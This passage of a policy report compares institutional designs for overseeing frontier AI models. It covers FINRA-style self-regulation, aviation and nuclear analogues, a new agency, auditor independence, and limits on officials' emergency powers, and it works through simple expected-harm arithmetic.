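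Sunstein (2003) objected in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because doing nothing is risky too. Applied to AI, it would block a new model until its developer proved it safe, and block a licensing board until the legislature proved that nobody would abuse it. Sunstein objected to considering the risks on only one side, but he accepted in *The Paralyzing Principle* that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster.

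The burden of proof can instead depend on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a harmful board would do 20 units of harm, while failing to create a useful one would allow 5. The legislature should create the board only if it is at least 80% confident that the board would be useful (20 / (20 + 5)). If voters could easily abolish a harmful board, so that it did only 5 units of harm, 50% confidence would be enough. If a useful board would prevent 80 units of harm and a harmful one would still do 20, 20% confidence would be enough.

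Past experience is only a weak basis for that confidence. Wiener thought three decades of risk regulation had almost certainly done more good than harm overall, but acknowledged that this was hard to test because nobody can observe the same decades without the regulation. His judgement is a reason not to presume a new regulator will fail, but AI regulators could differ greatly from the agencies he had in mind.

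The burden of proof can also be divided between developers and the government. Developers are best placed to show what their most capable models can do, so it makes sense to require them to provide evidence of safety before release. It also makes sense for the government to justify each power it seeks, since it is best placed to explain why it needs that power. A legislature could therefore accept the case for testing models and still reject a power to withdraw them without a hearing, if ministers could not show that a faster hearing would leave the public in danger.

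## Which designs make an oversight body less dangerous?

A legislature that wants AI models tested has to decide who employs the testers, who pays them and who can overrule them. The heads of three AI companies have proposed borrowing from other industries. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published an essay on 14 July 2026 calling for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed an agency modelled on aviation regulation, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed an international body based on nuclear governance. Ramzanali and Lenhart, who object to governing AI with laws written for other purposes, favour a new expert agency.

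All four proposals leave details open. The table shows how the institutions they copy work, and the usual form of a new American agency.

| Model | Who pays | Who appoints its leaders | What it may compel | Who reviews its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | The brokers it oversees | Its member firms and its own board | Brokers must join and obey its rules, and it can fine or expel them | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), then federal courts |
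| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Taxes on air travel, plus general taxation | The president, with the Senate's consent | It can refuse to certify an aircraft, ground it or revoke a licence | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) for licences, and federal courts |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Member countries | A board of 35 countries, with the approval of the full membership | Only inspections that a country has agreed to | Its board, which can report violations to the UN Security Council |
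| New expert agency | Congress, perhaps with industry fees | The president, with the Senate's consent | Whatever its statute allows | Federal courts and Congress |

### Borrowing from the brokers

*A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) describes the oversight body Hassabis proposed, which would be funded by the leading AI companies and have independent technical experts and people from the open-source community on its board. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing at least 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, the government could require them for any model distributed in the United States.

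Two differences weaken the comparison between an AI oversight body and FINRA, which oversees brokers. FINRA covers more than 3,000 firms, according to TNW's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*. If they all paid the same fee, losing one would cost FINRA 0.03% of its income, while an AI body funded equally by five frontier developers would lose 20% if one left. FINRA also has little to do with approving new investment products, whereas checking models before release would be the AI body's main job.

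Nor is FINRA's own record reassuring. Its former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay one now and then than to comply. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which looked at the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". FINRA labelled none, although SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved it. (SLCG works with securities litigators, who benefit when regulators look lax.)

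In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026), Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute argues that a self-regulatory body could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it. He warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio wants a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory, and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

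Better Markets, a financial markets watchdog, points out a danger that AI researchers seldom mention: anyone who sees a model a month before release may learn something that moves share prices. Its *Response to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' Request for Information* (2026) therefore asks for trading restrictions and information barriers for everyone with access. It also says reviewers must be independent of the companies and have enough resources to keep up. These proposals concern the government's own voluntary review, but a private examiner with shares in a chipmaker would have the same temptation to trade.

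### A more detailed version

Most of these criticisms concern who pays and who governs. Mark Thomas, who proposed a FINRA for AI in April, tries to answer them in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). He argues that every kind of regulator can be captured or can overreach, and that good design can limit both.

Thomas would raise the money through a levy on companies that supply computing power, with upper and lower limits set in the statute. When a developer stopped seeking licences from the imaginary licensing board, the board lost 12% of its budget. Under Thomas's levy, that developer would keep paying as long as it rented chips in the country. The statute would also have to cover computing power that a company such as Google supplies to itself, or one of the largest developers would escape much of the charge.

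Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, as on FINRA's board, which has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Developers would elect the industry governors jointly, so that no company had a seat of its own. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

A majority that small is fragile. If the ten industry governors voted together on a 22-member board, they would need only two of the other twelve. Suppose each independent governor has a 10% chance of siding with industry, and they decide separately. The chance that at least two do so is about 34%. With 16 independent governors and 6 from industry, industry would need six independent votes, and the chance would be about 0.3%. Developers are rivals, as Thomas could point out, and on most questions they will probably rarely vote as a block, but they probably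 would on the size of the fines.

Thomas's appointment method also favours the industry. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents, so developers could block anyone they expected to be tough. The federal supervisor could reject a candidate who seemed too soft, but could not appoint a tougher one.

Thomas would let the supervisor ask the industry for a rule on a subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the industry's answer was inadequate. Examiners, separate from the staff who design the tests, would audit training, monitoring and finished models, including models a developer uses only internally. A developer could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court. Membership would start with companies that maintain a model trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. The supervisor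 would control that threshold, because established companies would be tempted to set it to suit themselves.

A self-regulatory organisation is only as accountable as the agency that supervises it. The Treasury-backed plan reportedly gives that role to the SEC. Thomas points out that the SEC has unmatched experience of supervising such bodies but lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge tests for cyber or biological dangers, so it might notice a skipped test but be unable to tell whether the test was any good. He would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre.

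### Too private or too federal

The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free enterprise, thinks no redesign would help. Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA itself violates the Appointments Clause of the US Constitution. The clause requires officers who exercise executive power to take office through a process that involves Congress, usually Senate confirmation. FINRA's staff enforce federal law but did not take office that way.

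Morgan objects to the feature that Thomas values most, a private board that the president cannot dismiss. Thomas relies on such a board because the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, but Morgan sees power beyond the president's control as the constitutional defect. Thomas also requires the supervisor to approve every rule. That requirement addresses a different doctrine, the limit on delegating government power to private parties, and does not settle how the people who use that power should get their jobs.

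Cato, a libertarian think tank, argues from the history of securities regulation. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted stock exchanges to lead while the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975, after self-regulation had fallen short. More recently, the federal appeals court in Washington found that FINRA, a private regulator of brokers, probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the case. Both changes made private regulation more accountable but slower, and speed was a main reason for using it.

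Cato would split the work among several private bodies. One for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. Private experts would write standards and run tests. A federal agency would either make any decision to compel disclosure, impose penalties or block a release, or promptly review it before it took effect. Existing regulators can also act within their own fields. PYMNTS reported that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks.

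When evaluators compete, a developer can apply to one after another until one approves its model, a problem Cato acknowledges. Suppose there are three evaluators, and each independently has an 80% chance of catching a dangerous model. A developer that may apply to only one has a 20% chance of getting the model through, but one that may try all three has about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8^3). To prevent this, evaluators would have to share their refusals and honor each other's.

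Defenders of a FINRA-style body for AI mostly cite speed. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI develops faster than federal agencies can write rules. A year earlier, the same outlet published an article that called for abolishing self-regulatory organisations because they are opaque and unaccountable.

### Where the White House plan stands

Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it.

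In August President Trump and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta discussed the proposal by phone. A senior White House official told Politico that Zuckerberg opposed it. Another person familiar with the call said that Trump had initiated it, and that Zuckerberg did not ask him to change his position but wanted any appointees to share Trump's light-touch approach. Meta declined to comment. In public, Zuckerberg has argued that delaying a model by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China.

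TNW reported that the plan was still under consideration after the call and noted that no public analysis compares the drawbacks of a month's delay with its benefits. The drawbacks would depend partly on when the month began, since giving an examiner access while the developer was still using the model internally might delay the public release very little.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, prefers an even lighter system, modelled on the film industry's voluntary ratings. He has called the regulator "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

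Officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Amodei told reporters that the voluntary accord of 29 September was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility, Basu reported.

### Aviation and nuclear inspection

An agency modelled on the FAA would depend less on the industry's goodwill. It could refuse to certify a model or suspend one already in use. Commercial flying has become extremely safe under this kind of regulation, although the 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of relying too heavily on the manufacturer's employees. Air crashes, like boiler explosions, give regulators clear feedback, and investigators can usually work out the cause.

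Aviation offers a useful check on emergency powers. The FAA can suspend a pilot's or an airline's certificate at once, but the holder has 48 hours to ask the NTSB, a separate body, to review whether an emergency exists. The NTSB must decide that question within five days and the whole case within 60. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June order against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models came with no comparable review.

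The IAEA is much weaker by design. It can expose cheating but relies on governments to stop it. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors checked the sites Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The agency later gained wider rights of access in countries that agreed to them. In 1993 it reported North Korea to the Security Council for breaking its inspection agreement, but North Korea went on to test a nuclear bomb in 2006.

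A nuclear-style AI body would be hard to abuse domestically because an inspector with no police or licensing power can't order a company to censor a chatbot. Powerful member countries might still use inspections to learn one another's secrets. An international body would also leave most everyday harms to national regulators, so countries would still need domestic oversight bodies.

### A new agency

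One clear advantage of Ramzanali and Lenhart's remedy over the arrangements of 2026 is that Congress would decide in advance when officials may delay or withdraw a model. Officials would not have to stretch export-control or procurement law to do it, and courts could judge their orders against a statute about AI.

Thomas agrees that a new agency offers the cleanest slate, but thinks it would be the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to set up. Staffing is another obstacle. He estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, the imaginary licensing board's 150 evaluators would cost $150 million, 1.5 times its whole budget. He concedes that Congress could in theory let an agency pay such salaries and raise its own money, but says it has never given a direct regulator all the advantages it gives self-regulatory organisations.

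A new agency would also be vulnerable to pressure from the president. Its leaders might lose their jobs for refusing a political order, however much they knew about AI. Experts without job security are a poor defence against abuse of power, so the agency's statute would have to rely more on limits that a court can enforce.

### Neutral money and guaranteed access

In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue that the legal form of the regulator matters less than how its work is divided and paid for. They would separate three jobs:

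- **Writing the standards.** No money from AI companies should pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean.
- **Building the tools.** Companies could fund shared testing equipment through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which would make different evaluators' results comparable.
- **Testing the models.** Public-interest institutions should do this. A defence research organisation such as RAND could work with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

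The Gujarat trial supports the general idea, since auditors reported more honestly when a central fund paid them and the companies they audited didn't choose them. But the trial kept skilled auditors in the system, and it may be hard to find enough neutral money to pay skilled people to work on AI standards. Foundations are an obvious source, but some of their donors have invested in AI companies.

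The proposal would also tie funding to access. A developer would promise several years of money and access to its models, including unreleased ones, in a single agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either one after a bad report. The developer could then no longer threaten not to invite an evaluator back. However, a contract works only if someone is willing to enforce it, and a statutory right of access would be harder to escape.

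The proposed conflict-of-interest rules are meant to make evaluation a career rather than a step toward a job at a developer. Another proposal is to offer scholarships in return for public service, which intelligence agencies already do to compete with private salaries.

One proposal sets three tiers of secrecy. The public would see unclassified ratings, the developer would receive confidential findings, and only cleared officials would see the details of dangerous capabilities. A hospital could then learn that a model had done badly without learning how to misuse it. The proposal calls for settling these tiers before the first classified finding, because officials tend to expand secrecy when nobody has defined its limits. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August and had still not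 released it in September.

They add that early ratings should carry only provisional confidence, and that evaluators should certify a company's continuing testing and monitoring instead of a model on a particular day. No one has yet tried the whole arrangement, so the evidence for it concerns its individual parts.

### Who hires the auditor?

Unlike the White House accord, Illinois law makes independent audits compulsory for frontier developers. This prevents developers from avoiding an audit, but it does not by itself make the auditor independent. Under the usual form of such a law, the company hires and pays the auditor, as public companies do with their accountants, so a strict auditor may lose the next contract.

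Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the state's attorney general would license private organisations to certify AI developers, and certification would give a developer a defence in some lawsuits over harm caused by its models. Developers would choose whether to seek a certificate and which organisation to ask, and would presumably provide most of the certifiers' income.

The legal defence gives developers a reason to take part, but it also makes a lenient certifier more valuable to them. If a certificate would save a developer $50 million in expected damages, the developer could pay a lenient certifier several times the cost of an honest review and still save money. The attorney general's power to revoke a certifier's licence would help only if somebody checked the certifier's work.

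Under either approach, the state could borrow from Gujarat by collecting a levy, assigning auditors at random from a qualified list and having a second team repeat some of the tests. With only a few qualified firms, random assignment would be less effective than it was in Gujarat, because a developer might soon learn to keep all of them happy.

### Limits on officials

Making an oversight body independent of industry does not stop a minister from punishing a critic. The usual protections against such punishment are older than AI, and the evidence that they work is mostly historical.

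When an oversight body gives written reasons for a decision, a court can test them. In 2019 the US Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question from the census because the commerce secretary's explanation appeared contrived, and the government dropped the question. Judge Rita Lin likewise relied on differences between the Pentagon's public attacks on Anthropic and the memo it produced afterwards. But a careful official can write a more convincing pretext, so written reasons work best alongside records of how the agency treated similar companies.

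Expiry dates on an agency's powers force the legislature to vote again to keep them. An expiry date helped end the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, when part of the Patriot Act was about to lapse. Congress had renewed the same powers several times and changed course only after Edward Snowden revealed how the agency was using them. Expiry dates are a much weaker safeguard when legislators don't know how the powers are being used.

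Judicial review can undo an abuse, as Lin's ruling showed. But her final judgment came almost six months after the designation, and an appeals court upheld a similar designation under another law. Cato recommends fixed deadlines for agency review, a designated court, and a rule on whether a model may stay in use with extra safeguards during an appeal. Courts also need a law that allows them to review the decision, and export-control law largely does not.

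In the 1970s, Congress took safety rules away from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had also been promoting nuclear power, and gave them to a new regulator. This removed an obvious conflict of interest but did not make the new regulator good at its job. The accident at Three Mile Island happened four years after it opened. AI oversight could be divided in a similar way, with one office testing a model, another deciding whether to withdraw it, and a third hearing any appeal.

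The data on whistleblowers is better. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where they can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% elsewhere. The industries differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. An employee who reports a hidden danger at an AI company recovers no money for the government, so a reward would need another source.

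Thomas would give safety staff at AI companies a professional licence that they could take to another employer, and a committee that could contact the regulator's board directly. These measures might have helped the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed after they dealt with METR, depending on what they shared. The regulator's own employees need protection too, because they are the most likely to know that a minister has asked for a favour.

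### When safeguards conflict

Keeping industry out of an oversight body can also keep out people who understand AI. The Trump administration replaced its original choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn. The next director resigned after about three months.

Banning former industry staff from examining AI models could make the public more or less safe, depending on how skilled they are and how often sympathy with the industry biases them. Suppose they would catch 80% of dangerous models when they judge fairly, but 20% of the time they approve a dangerous model out of sympathy. They would catch 64% overall (0.8 × 0.8). If examiners with no industry experience would catch 60% and are never biased, the ban would make the public slightly less safe. If sympathy affected 40% of cases instead, the former industry staff would catch only 48%, and the ban would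 make the public safer. Mixed teams might do better than either group, with former industry staff designing tests and outsiders deciding what counts as a pass.

Limits on officials can be costly in an emergency. In the earlier jailbreak example, a serious jailbreak would do $200 million of damage a day, and a shutdown would cost users $10 million a day. If a judge had to approve every shutdown in advance and took three days, a serious jailbreak would do $600 million of damage before the shutdown began. If officials could act first and the judge took 14 days to overturn a mistake, each unjustified shutdown would cost users $140 million. Acting first is then better as long as at least 19% of shutdowns are justified (140 / 740). With aviation's five-day limit, an unjustified shutdown would cost $50 million, and the threshold would fall to about 8% (50 / 650).

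Those calculations treat a wrongful order as a temporary loss of service. But an official who wants to frighten a company may need the order to last only a few days, and other companies will notice. A legislature could reduce that danger by making emergency orders expire automatically and barring officials from reissuing them on the same evidence.

The table compares the designs in their basic form, without these safeguards. The entries are judgements, and a single clause in a statute could change several of them.

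| Design | Governance failure | Regulatory capture | Abuse of power | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA-style body | Quick and expert, but may be lenient | High risk, because a few developers pay and help to govern | Harder for a president to direct, but can exclude a company from the market | Established developers may shape the rules for newcomers |
| Aviation-style agency | Strong powers, but relies on developers' knowledge | Moderate risk, as with the 737 MAX | Serious risk without prompt outside review | One agency controls every release, though courts and Congress can overrule it |
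| Nuclear-style international body | Can find violations but not stop them | Powerful countries are a bigger worry than companies | Low risk at home, some risk of spying | Low risk if it only inspects, high if it also develops AI |
| New expert agency | Rules fit AI, but it is slow to create and hard to staff | Moderate risk, depending on pay and later jobs | Serious risk if the president can dismiss its leaders | Depends on how many powers Congress gives it |
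| Cato's specialised bodies | Some dangers may fall between them | Developers may seek out the most lenient | Lower risk, because public agencies keep the coercive powers | Low risk, because no single body decides everything |
| Private audits, as in Illinois and SB 813 | False assurance if the audits are poor | High risk where the developer chooses and pays | Low risk, because auditors cannot give orders | Low risk from the state, but little check on the largest developers |
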